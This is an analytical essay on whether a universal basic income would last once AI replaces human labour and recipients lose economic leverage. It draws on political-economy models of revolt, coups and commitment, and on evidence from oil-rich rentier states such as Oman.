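# Whether universal basic income protects people who no longer hold economic bargaining power

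## The claim that a basic income can be taken back

Universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment to every member of a society, with no means test or work requirement. *About basic income*, by the Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN), an educational charity, also specifies that the payment goes to individuals rather than households. The definition does not set the amount or the source of the money, and proposals differ widely on both.

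Supporters have long argued for UBI as a cure for poverty and insecurity in economies where most adults work. Progress in AI has given it a larger possible role, because if machines come to do most paid work, UBI might be most people's only income for life. Critics object that people in that position could not defend the payment. They argue that governments and companies look after workers partly because they need them. If their work were no longer needed, whoever funded the payment could cut it, and recipients would have no labor to withhold in response.

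The objection describes what would follow if there were *labour-replacing AI*, meaning AI and robots that do nearly all paid work better or more cheaply than people. *Leverage* is the power to harm a government or company, or to withhold something it needs. Voters, rioters, suppliers and conscripts all have it. *Economic bargaining power* is the leverage that comes from work, taxes or spending that others depend on. A nurse who threatens to resign is using economic bargaining power, while a pensioner who threatens to vote for the other party is using leverage that does not come from the economy.

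### Who now proposes the payments

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that large and permanent job losses would probably call for "long-term income support for a significant fraction of the labor force". He named UBI as one mechanism and suggested funding it through "taxes on relevant companies" or a higher tax on capital gains. He also suggested accounts that give each citizen some capital. He called lasting job loss undesirable and dangerous, and listed income support after milder measures, such as wage insurance and tax incentives for firms that avoid layoffs.

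In a post on X on 17 April 2026, Elon Musk called for "Universal HIGH INCOME via checks issued by the Federal government" as the best answer to unemployment from AI (The Washington Times, 2026). He added that AI and robots would produce so many goods that the payments would cause no inflation. Karl Widerquist, a longtime UBI advocate, replied in *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income* (2026) that this is UBI under a new name, since a basic income is a floor under other income, however high that floor is. According to Knight (2026) in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has moved from cash alone towards ownership stakes for citizens.

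Neither Musk's post nor Amodei's essay explains what would keep the payments going. Amodei comes closer when he says that fast growth should create the tax base for shared prosperity, but that only addresses whether a government could afford the income. Critics have concentrated on whether a government would still choose to pay it twenty years later.

### How the claim developed

Shai Shapira raised this worry before the current wave of AI, in Quillette's *Universal Basic Income And The Threat of Tyranny* (October 2017). He saw a pattern across history in which states grant political rights to the people whose contributions they need. In an example he took from Plato, Greek cities that fought with hoplites, heavy infantry who bought their own armour, tended towards oligarchy because the poor could not afford to serve. Cities that fought with warships tended towards democracy because they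 needed many rowers. Shapira saw the same pattern in modern oil exporters, few of which are democracies, and concluded that a UBI "makes the citizens unnecessary to the government".

Shapira then considered what threats such citizens could still make. People who pay no taxes cannot threaten to withhold them. An uprising of tens of thousands can paralyse an industrial economy, but even millions of protesters in an oil state do little to interrupt its rulers' income. These citizens would therefore depend on the good will of those in power, which he expected to last "one or two generations".

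In the future Shapira imagined, a small minority still works and supports everybody else, and much of his essay concerns that minority's resentment. He asked whether the workers would pay for non-working families with ten or twenty children, or accept a vote by non-workers to raise their own income. He thought it quite possible that the workers would take political rights away from the rest, and that they might even have to.

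*The benevolence of the butcher*, a 2023 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, considers an economy in which not even a minority of people work. Its writer argues that owners have always needed workers, both as customers and because capital multiplies labour. Even the most productive factory needs some human work, since "a thousand times zero is zero". Once AI and robots supply the labour, a group of perhaps 10,000 owners could trade machine-made goods among themselves and leave everyone else to fend for themselves. The title alludes to Adam Smith's remark that we owe our dinner to the butcher's self-interest and not to his kindness. Altman had proposed, in an earlier manifesto, to tax capital and share the proceeds with the public. The LessWrong writer answers that this would make us depend on the butcher's kindness again, and that while some companies might be generous, they would be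 "the exception, not the rule".

Altman's plan to fund a basic income by taxing companies depends on their kindness only if they have become stronger than the state, because states can collect taxes by force whether or not the owners agree. Otherwise, the plan depends on what the state does with the money, and the question becomes whether the government has its own reasons to keep paying people a basic income.

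The post ends with five possible escapes, none of which fully satisfies its writer. One is to give every citizen a fragment of a cryptographic key, so that no order to the AI takes effect unless a large number of people agree. The scheme is vague, and the writer admits to not knowing how to build it, but it is meant to deliberately give people the veto they used to have as a side effect of their work.

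In their series *The Intelligence Curse* (April 2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that states, corporations and bureaucracies look after ordinary people for two reasons. People yield a return through taxes or profits, and they affect who holds power through votes or credible threats to a regime. Drago and Laine see schools, roads, reliable courts and family leave as investments that make sense while the return lasts. The title adapts the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to serve their citizens badly. The series followed Laine's December 2024 essay on capital and human ambition, which Drago built on in a first version of *The Intelligence Curse* early in 2025 that he has since marked as out of date.

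In this version, a basic income is one of many things that stop paying for themselves, and it is no more vulnerable than the rest. Drago and Laine expect most people, at best, to depend on "benevolent charity". They also argue, as the earlier writers had not, that a country that taxed its AI companies to fund a UBI could fall behind rivals that did not.

Joanna Bryson, who teaches the governance of AI at the Hertie School, reaches a similar conclusion by considering employment. In *Basic Income Is Posthumanist* (2025), she revisits her earlier testimony to members of the British Parliament, in which she called employment a form of security. She argues that people are safer when somebody depends on them, for their skill or for the wages they pay, and that a basic income disconnects them from that web and makes them "expendable, at least in the eyes of tyrants". She suggests that some technologists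 like UBI for exactly this reason, since a payer who can no longer afford to keep everyone alive "can just cut off the spigot". Bryson offers this as a possible explanation of their motives and gives no evidence for it, but the payer would be able to stop the payments whatever those motives were.

These writers disagree about what makes people dispensable. Shapira and Bryson blame the basic income itself, which they say detaches people from the economy, while the LessWrong writer and Drago and Laine blame AI. If the income is the cause, a country can protect people by not introducing it, and Bryson would prefer higher minimum wages and better working conditions. But if AI is the cause, withholding the income leaves people without money and does not restore their bargaining power. Where AI replaces labour, the second explanation must be right, because wages would disappear with or without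 a UBI. The claim that a basic income can be taken back is then a reason not to leave people dependent on it alone, rather than an argument against paying it.

### Four ways to lose the income

A payer can take an income back without stopping it. *Withdrawal* here means any loss of a promised payment, and it takes four forms:

- Abolition: the payer ends the scheme. Bryson's closed spigot is the plain case.
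- Erosion: the payment continues while its value falls. A UBI with a fixed money amount soon becomes irrelevant in a growing economy, an example from *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026).
- New conditions: the payer starts to ask for something in return. When a guaranteed income was before the US government in the Nixon years, a spokesperson for the National Association of Manufacturers wanted union members to lose it the moment a labour dispute began, as Widerquist recounts.
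- Exclusion: the payer drops some of the recipients. Shapira imagined working people voting to cut off Nazis and terrorists first, and then acquiring a taste for it.

A basic income can shrink relative to the rest of the economy without anyone deciding to cut it. If a government fixes the payment at $1,000 a month, prices stay level and output per head grows by 10 per cent a year, the payment halves relative to output per head in a little over seven years. Recipients can still buy what they bought before, but they have fallen far behind everyone who owns a share of the growth. The usual safeguard is to tie the payment to total output, disposable income or the stock of capital, but a government can repeal that rule too. A government can also exclude particular groups with little public opposition, because most recipients keep their money and have little reason to object until their own group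 is threatened.

### The argument in four premises

None of these writers sets the reasoning out formally. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. Governments and companies provide for people who repay them or can threaten them.
2. Labour-replacing AI ends the repayment.
3. It also weakens the threats.
4. Nothing else makes a future payer go on paying.

So the income lasts only as long as the payer wishes.

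Premise 1 is often true in ordinary life. In one of Drago and Laine's examples, a Silicon Valley firm does its engineers' laundry because the engineers can leave. But by Drago and Laine's own account, the premise does not always hold. They give three reasons why states have come to care more about people over the past few centuries: the moral and political changes that followed the Enlightenment, the wealth and technology that made help affordable, and incentives. AI would remove the incentives, but they expect it to make help much more affordable and to affect morals in some complicated way. Premise 1 is therefore a prediction about which of the three will matter most once they no longer all lead states to care more about people.

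Drago and Laine base that bet on long-run history. They cite the historian Ian Morris, who argued that values and social structures change with the technology a society lives by. In his account, almost all farming societies were hierarchical, while industry rewarded educated workers and freer markets. These patterns unfold over centuries, so they are a poor guide to how long a rich democracy would keep up a popular payment after the incentive had gone. Whether the payment lasted thirty years or three hundred would matter a great deal to the people living on it.

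Premise 2 is true of wages almost by definition, but for taxes it is a forecast. In 2022, company taxes made up 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, and governments still rely largely on taxing what people earn and spend. Drago and Laine expect the company share to rise as wages disappear. They suggest using it to measure the curse, which they say is taking hold once a state's accounts look like those of an oil exporter.

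Recipients' spending is the hardest case for this claim. The economist Robert Reich, whom Knight quotes, hopes that AI executives will realise how much they need a public with money to buy what AI produces. Individual firms might well need such customers. But companies that together pay $100 in tax to fund a UBI get at most $100 back in sales, and they have to hand over goods to get it. As a group, they would do better to keep the goods. The extra sales could help them all in a slump, when machines stand idle, and one firm may gain if others pay the tax. Neither case gives recipients lasting leverage over the payer, because the money they would threaten not to spend comes from the payer.

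Premise 3 covers several kinds of threat, and AI does not affect them equally. People without jobs cannot strike. The argument about revolt depends on who carries the weapons. Rulers have always needed soldiers and police, who sometimes refuse to fire, and *The benevolence of the butcher* points out that a robot army never will. Drago and Laine also point to cheap autonomous drones and to surveillance that could spot nearly every serious threat in advance. Amodei, who is not arguing against basic income, also fears that a fully automated drone army could obey unlawful orders that trained humans would be more likely to resist.

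His remedies show how premise 3 might be false even if premise 2 is true. He wants to ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and give courts or a legal review panel an off switch for such systems. A country could automate its warehouses and hospitals and still keep people in its police force. Elections are another gap in the argument, because Drago and Laine count votes among the reasons the powerful care about people, and labour-replacing AI does not itself cancel elections. Shapira's answer was that the workers might disenfranchise everybody else, but full automation would leave few workers to do it.

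The argument depends most on premise 4, which has the least support. It is a universal negative, so one dependable substitute for leverage would refute it. The obvious candidates are voting rights, ownership of capital and constitutional guarantees. Drago and Laine recommend versions of the last two: a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund) with compulsory payouts to citizens, and constitutional duties on governments to meet basic needs. They also warn that "institutional solutions alone won't be stable", so they put much of their effort into technology that keeps people economically useful for longer. The LessWrong writer is harsher about ownership and calls shares "just pieces of paper" if a handful of people control the machines.

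Drago and Laine take their positive argument for premise 4, which is about competition, from *Anarchy as Architect*, a 2024 model by MacInnes and colleagues in which states can keep only the social arrangements that let them survive against rivals. If a new technology makes a harsher society more competitive, kinder societies may have to copy it. A generous payer would then also need to be strong enough to stay generous despite the competition.

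The strength of this claim depends on how much the basic income costs relative to output. Widerquist and Jack Rossbach estimate that a UBI just large enough to end official poverty in the United States would cost 2.67 per cent of GDP today, compared with more than 9 per cent half a century ago. That estimate is for an economy where most people earn wages, and the cost would be much higher if few did. Growth would still reduce the cost as a share of GDP each year if the payment stayed at the poverty line. If the payment rose with output, that share would not fall, so keeping the income from eroding relative to output would also leave the government with more to gain from cutting it.

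### How much follows

The argument is that a basic income depends on what the payer wants, but it doesn't establish what the payer will want. People who use it draw conclusions of very different strength: that the payer can, probably will, or certainly will withdraw the income.

The claim that a basic income can be taken back doesn't depend on predicting that it will be. If recipients cannot penalize the payer for stopping and nothing else binds the payer, the payer is free to stop, a point Bryson illustrates with the image of a spigot. Even if the payments continued for a century, recipients would still depend on the payer's permission. Drago and Laine think common sense should make anyone worry about the long-run stability of "any arrangement where you have no power".

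Shapira holds that the payer will probably stop, and Drago and Laine and the LessWrong writer hold roughly the same view. This claim requires a motive for stopping and enough time, since even a small yearly chance of withdrawal adds up. If that chance stays at *p*, the income has a (1 − *p*)^*t* chance of surviving *t* years. The chance of it lasting fifty years is about 36 per cent if *p* is 2 per cent, and about 95 per cent if *p* is one in a thousand. These values of *p* are illustrations, and none of the writers offers an estimate for a society with labour-replacing AI.

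We also have no reason to expect *p* to stay constant. If people rely more on the money each year and politicians become less willing to cut it, *p* falls and the income could last indefinitely. If people who never promised to keep paying replace the scheme's founders, *p* rises. The best available evidence on whether *p* tends to rise or fall comes from existing payments to people without economic bargaining power.

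Drago and Laine do not claim that a basic income will certainly be taken back. They write that an incentive does not mean something "will certainly happen", because cultures, governments and institutions have a great deal of inertia. Their best case is a world like a much richer and more unequal Norway, where everyone lives well on wealth that machines produce, though hardly anyone can improve their position. Drago's first version, a few months earlier, was more strongly worded. He wrote that rentier states, which live mainly on income from a resource such as oil, leave all but a few in abject poverty "in most cases", which became "in many cases" in the April series. He also expected the outcome to be fixed within one to five years of AI overtaking people at most economic activity. The claim that support will certainly end would be false if even one payer kept supporting people who lack leverage.

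### The power to say no

Many supporters of UBI believe almost the opposite, that a basic income creates bargaining power. BIEN's *ai is speeding up the deadline for basic income* (2026) bases its case on people's need for security and for a stronger position in dealing with employers, landlords, creditors and bureaucracies.

Widerquist argues that a worker today can turn down any one employer but not all of them, because the alternative is destitution. A UBI large enough to live on would give each person "the power to say no to any and all employment", as he puts it in a 2025 draft, and employers would then have to raise pay and improve conditions until people accepted. Unions would gain what he calls, borrowing a phrase, an "inexhaustible strike fund". Domestic servants and migrant labourers would gain most, because they have the least to fall back on now. In *The Voluntary-Participation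 Ideal* he describes the income as an internal exit option that improves the terms even for people who never use it.

This describes an economy that runs on human labour well, and the manufacturers who wanted strikers to forfeit their guaranteed income seem to have believed it. But a worker's refusal hurts an employer only if the employer wants the work. Suppose a worker brings in $4,000 a month for a firm and nothing else can do the job. A refusal costs the firm up to $4,000 a month, and a UBI lets the worker hold out for a good part of that. If a machine can do the same job for $200 a month, a refusal costs the firm at most $200, so the firm will never offer the worker more than that. A higher UBI makes the worker more willing to refuse, but it doesn't increase the firm's loss.

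Some of the power a basic income gives people would survive the end of paid work. Widerquist also has in mind people who need money to leave an abusive partner, and a UBI would help them with or without a labour market. Landlords and shops would still compete for recipients' money. But all of this depends on the money arriving, and a basic income strengthens people against nearly everyone they deal with except whoever pays it, since declining the payment is no threat to the payer. In an economy without jobs, voting would be one of the few checks left on the powerful, and Widerquist doesn't have much faith in it. He likens it to a multiple-choice test, held once every so many years, among candidates whom rich donors have already approved.

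Widerquist bases his own case on the present economy. He regards UBI as already overdue because of low wages, inequality and insecure work, and he notes that American unemployment is no higher than in the 1960s after half a century of automation. The critics are describing a different economy, so he and they could both be right. The timing of a UBI would then matter a good deal, because workers who received it while employers still needed them could use it to build unions and other organisations, some of which might outlast the jobs.

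The Citizen's Basic Income Trust, a British group that promotes research on UBI, also assumes, without saying so, that jobs will be available in its direct reply to Shapira. The Trust disputes his picture of a population that drifts out of economic life. It cites evidence that the yearly dividend Alaska pays its residents has raised employment. It adds that means-tested benefits shrink as a person earns more, so replacing them with a UBI would let people keep more of each extra pound and give them more reason to work. These are fair points against Shapira's original argument, which blamed the income for making citizens unnecessary, because an income that draws people into work does not have that effect. They do not answer his later version, because better incentives to look for a job are of no use where machines do the jobs more cheaply.

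The Trust's remaining argument cites research suggesting that people who pay income tax are more likely to vote according to their convictions. It proposes to fund a UBI by cutting the personal allowance, the income that British taxpayers keep free of tax, so that more people would pay income tax and vote as they believe. Shapira, however, was asking why a government would go on respecting the vote at all, which research on how people vote does not address. The proposal also depends on people having wages to tax. If most people had no income except the UBI, taxing it would only return money the government had just paid out.

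## Why a promise of income needs someone who can enforce it

Shapira asked why a government would keep respecting the votes of people it did not need. Economists usually approach this by working out what those people could do if the government stopped. In *Our Argument*, a chapter of their book on why countries become democracies, Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) distinguish two sources of political power. *De jure* power comes from rules, as when a party governs after winning an election. *De facto* power is what a group can do to everyone else by force. People living on a basic income in a democracy have de jure power as long as elections continue. To stop someone from cancelling elections, they would need de facto power or some other leverage.

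### What people can withhold

Apart from voting, ordinary people have five main kinds of leverage. They can strike, refuse to pay tax, refuse to serve as soldiers or police, stop buying things, and revolt. Labour-replacing AI would weaken all five to different degrees.

People without jobs cannot strike, and technology also affects how easily people can organise. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026), which uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) to include robotics, sets out the argument that industrial cities and mass literacy made it easier for large groups to strike when rulers denied them the vote. People who never share a workplace would lose that advantage too. A few workers might still be able to strike effectively. For example, a hundred technicians who could shut down the power supply would have enormous leverage, but they could use it for themselves and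 ignore the millions living on a basic income.

Workers can put little pressure on a government by refusing to pay taxes once there are few wages to tax. That leverage passes to the companies that own the machines, because a handful of them could damage the budget by refusing to pay or moving abroad.

Military service has mattered for much longer than either. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of chariot warriors could carry bronze weapons, and they dominated the battlefield. Iron could arm much of the population. According to the history that Drago and Laine draw on in *The Intelligence Curse*, mass infantry then replaced the chariot elite, power spread and economic inequality fell. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes an unlikely but catastrophic risk that capable AI and robots could reverse this, because a country's military strength would no longer depend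 on the size of its population.

If owners' taxes funded the basic income, a boycott would still hurt a firm whose customers moved to a rival, but it would not hurt owners as a group.

People who are no longer economically useful can still threaten their rulers by revolting, but revolt is difficult. Acemoglu and Robinson point out that large numbers of people must organise even though each would prefer others to take the risk. They must then become an effective force, and the rulers must be unable to use the army to suppress them. The surveillance and robot armies that critics of UBI fear would make all of these conditions harder to meet.

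Revolt also depends on how suddenly people lose their income. In the model of Ova (2026), in *Crisis without Collapse*, people compare their income with what they are used to, and revolt becomes worth the risk only when the gap is large. After a sharp, lasting fall of size *Δ*, the opportunity for revolt stays open for about

*k* ≈ (1/*γ*) × ln(*Δ*/*ε*)

years, where *ε* is the smallest gap that makes people willing to act and *γ* is the speed at which they get used to having less. Using speeds from research on happiness, Ova calculates that a fall eight times the threshold gives people four to nine years. If income falls slowly enough for people to adjust as they go, the opportunity never opens, however large the total loss. Abolishing a basic income might therefore start a revolt when eroding it would not. A payment that merely falls behind a growing economy is safer still for the payer,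 since recipients never become poorer than they were.

These numbers are rough, partly because Ova assumes that people adjust to hardship at the same speed whether they are rating their happiness or considering revolt. He illustrates the result with four famous revolutions but does not count the times when a revolution was possible and none happened. He also argues that personalised news feeds make revolt harder by hiding how many others share a grievance, though he acknowledges studies in which social media in Russia and mobile phones in Africa increased protest.

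### Promises made under threat

Suppose a government facing a revolt promises everyone a basic income for life. Once the crowds go home, it has no reason to keep paying. The crowds can foresee this, so they don't go home. This is a *commitment problem*, in which people don't believe a promise because whoever made it will later gain by breaking it and nobody can stop them.

In 1839 J. R. Stephens, a campaigner for Chartism, a British working-class movement, called universal suffrage "a knife and fork question". He meant that the vote would bring every working man a good coat, a roof and a dinner. Acemoglu and Robinson think he was right to demand the vote rather than the dinner. A frightened elite could provide dinner and later stop, but the vote would give working people a say in what happened later.

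*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) models this reasoning. A rich elite rules a poor majority, and each year conditions favour revolt with probability *q*. A revolt in such a year succeeds but destroys part of the country's capital. The elite can prevent it by taxing itself and sharing the proceeds, or by giving the poor the vote. If the elite keeps power, it stops the payments as soon as the danger passes.

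Suppose an economy produces 100 a year, and its owners promise everyone else 20 a year but pay only when revolt is credible. If revolt is credible in half of all years, the expected payment is 10 a year. If it is credible in one year in twenty, the expected payment is 1. In Ova's illustration, each generation has one severe shock followed by six years of opportunity, so people can consider revolt about a fifth of the time. That would make the expected payment at most 4 a year, and less if people who are willing to revolt fail to organise.

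Suppose people value next year's money at 0.9 of this year's. A secure payment of 20 a year is then worth 20/(1 − 0.9), or 200. The owners' promise, made during a year of unrest, is worth 20 now plus 180 × *q* for later years. The total is 110 when *q* is 0.5 and only 29 when it is 0.05. In the second case, people who expect a revolt to bring them more than 29 but less than 200 will reject the promise, though they would accept the same income if it were secure.

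In the model, the remedy is to hold elections, which let the people who want the payment decide whether it continues. But if the poor are well organised and threaten revolt often, the elite can stay in power, because everyone expects that it will have to keep paying. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why nineteenth-century Germany, with its strong socialist party, built a welfare state without full democracy, while Britain and France extended the vote. *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) notes that they later corrected the formal result, so this section does not specify the exact dividing line between the two outcomes. The theory's fit with history is also disputed. *Democracy by Mistake* (Treisman, 2020) finds that most transitions to democracy were messier than a deliberate choice by rulers.

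If AI made threats of revolt rare, promises of income would be worth less, but rulers might still have to concede lasting rights when a threat did appear. If AI ended the threat altogether, an elite in this model would pay nothing and concede no rights. People would therefore be better off securing their rights while they can still threaten revolt.

Rulers may also bind themselves because secure rights encourage investment, a motive considered in *Why do elites extend property rights* (2024). That motive would be weak if machines did the work and their owners already had the capital, because most people would have little to invest that the elite needed.

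Acemoglu and Robinson expect the vote to last once people have it, because parties and unions form around elections and would fight to keep them. The majority may also gain more control over the army. If AI replaced labour, parties could survive, but unions would have little left to bargain with, and control of the army would depend on who could give orders to the machines.

### When owners can end elections

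Elections can secure an income only if they survive and voters choose to keep the income. The second condition is uncertain, since Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues conclude in *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality* that democracy can have ambiguous effects on inequality. If voters do support the payment, the remaining question is whether owners would try to end elections.

Acemoglu and Robinson (2001), in *A Theory of Political Transitions*, extended their model to include coups by the rich. A coup disrupts the economy and destroys part of that year's income, but frees the rich from taxes afterwards. Coups are more tempting when inequality is greater, because poor voters then choose higher taxes, and during a recession, because there is less income to lose. Voters can cut taxes to head off a coup, but they can't promise to keep them low once the danger has passed, so the rich have the same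 reason to distrust voters that the poor had to distrust the elite.

In the example, elections secure 20 a year for the public, worth 200 in total, and leave the owners 80 a year, worth 800. Suppose the owners are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about the average result. If they try to end elections, they have a 95 per cent chance of taking the public's share and a 5 per cent chance of losing everything. Their expected gain is 0.95 × 200, or 190, and their expected loss is 0.05 × 800, or 40, so they would make the attempt. The table shows what happens when output grows tenfold.

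| Output per year | Transfer per year | Expected gain | Expected loss | Does the attempt pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 190 | 40 | Yes |
| 1,000 | 20 | 190 | 490 | No |
| 1,000 | 200 | 1,900 | 400 | Yes |

One rule explains all three rows. Owners gain from trying whenever the transfer's share of output is larger than their chance of failure. Let *Y* be output, *T* the transfer and *s* the chance of success. The expected gain, *s* × *T*, is greater than the expected loss, (1 − *s*) × (*Y* − *T*), when *T*/*Y* > 1 − *s*.

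Abundance makes the payment safer only if the payment shrinks as a share of output. In the second row, output has grown tenfold while the payment has stayed at 20. The owners give up 2 per cent of output and would have to risk the other 98 per cent to get it back, so even selfish owners would leave the payment alone. This is what many people hope abundance will bring, with support for everyone costing so little that nobody bothers to stop it. In the third row, the payment grows with output, and owners have as strong a reason to attack it as they had before.

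Recipients would therefore have to choose between a secure income that falls steadily behind the rest of the economy and one that keeps up but gives owners a reason to attack it. If an attack has a 5 per cent chance of failing, recipients can safely receive at most 5 per cent of output. The scheme that Widerquist and Rossbach costed for the United States, at 2.67 per cent of GDP, would be safe if owners had a 95 per cent chance of success, but not if they had a 98 per cent chance.

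AI could also make the owners more likely to succeed in attacking the payment. If robots replaced soldiers who might disobey and the chance of success rose to 99 per cent, the owners' expected gain in the second row would be 198 and their expected loss only 98. The payment would again be worth attacking, even though it cost 2 per cent of output. Abundance protects the income only if the payment's share of output shrinks faster than the owners' chance of failure.

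The results depend heavily on the assumptions that owners are risk-neutral and that failed plotters lose everything. Most people are not risk-neutral, and an owner with 980 a year may have little use for another 20 and a great fear of losing everything. That makes abundance safer than the table suggests. But failed plotters do not always lose everything. If failure cost the owners only a tenth of their wealth, the expected loss in the second row would drop from 490 to 49, and the attempt would pay. In Acemoglu and Robinson's own model, the cost of a coup is a share of income, so multiplying everyone's capital by ten multiplies both the cost and the benefit, and growth alone makes no difference. They suggest that rich democracies may be more stable because their economies are steadier.

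Drago and Laine accept that abundance could soften competition and leave people materially well off. But they argue that neither competition nor greed has a natural limit, and they note that tensions between countries have risen during the richest period in history. Some things also stay scarce however much machines produce. Ova gives the example of status, which depends on rank, so one person can rise only if another falls. An owner who wants to be richer than a rival therefore still has a use for extra wealth.

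The table also covers only an all-or-nothing attempt to end elections. Owners could instead lobby to freeze the payment, which would risk very little and could still recover much of the money over time. Recipients would be safe from that only if owners preferred to keep paying.

### Why owners might pay anyway

Owners need customers, so they might want the public to have money. Saint-Paul (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy*, tests this in a model where owners control policy completely and AI has replaced skilled workers. People buy one of each good, starting with necessities and moving up to luxuries, until their money runs out. Each good has one owner who can produce it cheaply.

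Simple numbers in Saint-Paul's equations show how the owners' interests diverge. Suppose every good sells for 1 and costs 0.50 to make, and people earn 10 in wages. They buy the first ten goods, whose owners make 0.50 each, or 5 in total, while the owner of the twelfth good sells nothing. A one-third tax on profits would fund a basic income of 2, so people could buy twelve goods. The twelfth owner would make about 0.33 after tax, but each of the first ten would drop from 0.50 to about 0.33, and the owners' total profit would fall from 5 to 4.

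If the twelfth owner alone decided policy, there would be a basic income. Saint-Paul also considers owners who compete by offering politicians rewards for the policies they want. The policy that maximises total profit then wins, and there is no basic income, because the makers of necessities can outbid the makers of luxuries. In slides for an earlier version, *Artificial Intelligence, The Collapse of the Middle Class, and Oligarchy*, Saint-Paul (2024) gives the same reason as in the $100 tax example, that owners together cannot get back more than they hand over. In this example they get back only 50 cents on the dollar, because half the price of each good covers the cost of making it.

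The slides include one exception, which is that owners who value being in business for its own sake may prefer to block AI and keep the skilled workers who buy their goods. That would preserve jobs, but it would give owners no reason to fund an income for people without work.

In Saint-Paul's model, unskilled workers still earn a wage, so it does not cover AI that replaces their labour entirely. If that wage is zero, his equations give a basic income of zero at any tax rate, because all taxable profit in the model begins with workers' spending. In reality, owners could trade with one another and a government could tax that trade. But if owners do not gain as a group from funding customers who still earn something, they have even less reason to fund customers who earn nothing.

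Owners might also leave the public alone because they need the same laws. The economist Robin Hanson made this argument in *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about an economy run by computer emulations of human brains. Humans in that economy have no jobs and live on their investments, much as retirees do now. Hanson thought the emulations would be reluctant to seize human property because that would threaten the legal and financial institutions they used to keep the peace among themselves.

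Property law protects people who own something, but a government can repeal a tax-funded basic income without weakening any owner's claim to property. Owners might even regard the repeal as a defence of property. People who respect each other's property also don't always respect the property of outsiders. Carvalho's closest precedent for his worst case is the devastation of indigenous societies by colonialism. Colonial settlers commonly enforced property law among themselves while taking indigenous land.

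Trammell and Ho apply similar reasoning to taxes. If one rich citizen cheats, the others in effect punish the cheat, because their taxes fund the courts that make everyone pay. They keep paying because they would be punished too if they stopped. The rich could keep this up indefinitely without needing anything from the people who receive the money. Trammell and Ho also imagine a "philanthropic equilibrium" without taxes, in which robot owners do business only with others who make a yearly payment to the public.

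Suppose ten owners each pay 2 a year and gain 10 a year from dealing with the rest. An owner who stops paying alone saves 2 but loses 10. If all ten agree to stop, each saves 2 and loses nothing. The arrangement therefore deters individual cheats but does not stop the owners from changing the rules together, and the recipients are not part of that group. Trammell and Ho accept that a shock or a renegotiation among the wealthy could end the philanthropic version, and they know of nobody who proposes relying on it. Their tax example is stronger because changing tax law normally requires action by a government that voters can remove.

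The remaining possibility is that owners care about other people, and the data give some support for motives beyond fear. Ova compares Gini coefficients, which measure inequality from 0 (complete equality) to 1 (complete concentration). In 2019, inequality before taxes and benefits was almost identical in the United States (0.505) and Finland (0.512). After taxes and benefits, it was 0.395 in the United States and 0.273 in Finland. Ova's theory is that elites redistribute just enough to prevent revolt, but Finland does not look much closer to revolution than the United States. Political institutions and shared values probably explain much of the difference, though both countries still depend on human workers.

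Carvalho doubts that such values would outlast that dependence. He expects institutions built on empathy, national identity and mutual dependence to break if elites cut their ties with the public and retreat into "isolated palace households". This is part of his worst case, and he doesn't show that it would happen. Generosity might instead become easier to sustain, since in the second row of the table it costs the owners only 2 per cent of output.

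Even if some owners stayed generous, their share of total capital could shrink. Suppose two owners start with equal capital and each earn 10 per cent a year. One reinvests everything, while the other gives away 2 per cent of their capital each year, so it grows at 8 per cent. After fifty years, the generous owner's share of their combined capital has dropped from half to about 29 per cent. The yearly gift is by then nearly fifty times as large, so the recipients are much richer, but most of the capital belongs to the owner who never chose to support them.

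## How oil states treat citizens they do not need to tax

Rentier states already get most of their income from oil or another resource, so that income depends little on their citizens' work. The name comes from *rent*, which here means whatever a resource earns beyond the cost of producing it. If a barrel of oil costs $10 to pump and sells for $70, a government that owns the well makes $60, whether or not its citizens are educated. These states offer the closest evidence we have of how rulers treat people they do not need to tax.

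### Two opposite predictions

In 1987 Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani edited a book that shaped the study of oil states. Scholars in their tradition expect rulers to keep people politically quiet by giving the whole population generous welfare. But Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier (2004) and Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2009) built formal models in which a small elite keeps the money and everyone else goes without.

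In *From Rents to Welfare*, Eibl and Hertog (2023) find that rulers in these models have two motives for neglecting their citizens. First, schools and clinics make people more productive, but a ruler who does not tax them gets little of the gain. Second, healthy, educated people are better at organising against the ruler. Critics of basic income rely mostly on the first motive, but the second is worse for recipients because it gives a ruler a reason to withhold help even when it costs almost nothing.

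Each prediction has come true in at least one country. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource incomes between 1995 and 2014, a little over $8,000 per person, and each had lived under a single autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, when the Middle East average was 32. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell from 263 to 109, while the average for sub-Saharan Africa was 89. Child mortality normally includes infant deaths, so using one measure for both countries would not narrow the gap.

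Averages across many countries do not settle the matter either. Most of the statistical studies that Eibl and Hertog review link resource income to worse health and schooling, but most of them adjust for GDP per head, which oil itself raises. They therefore compare newly rich oil states with countries that became wealthy in other ways. A fairer comparison would be with the same country had it never found oil, which would probably have been poorer. *The Resource Curse Exorcised* (Smith 2013) comes closer by following countries that made major discoveries after 1950 and had not been resource-rich before. Incomes and education rose in those countries and infant mortality fell, but democratic institutions suffered.

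### Why Oman built schools

Oman struck oil in the mid-1960s, when it was one of the poorest countries in its region and most of its people could not read. Its ruler, Sultan Said, hated debt and thought little of schooling. He told British diplomats, whose records Eibl and Hertog use, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people." In 1968 he budgeted 75 per cent for defence, 1.3 per cent for health and 0.8 per cent for education.

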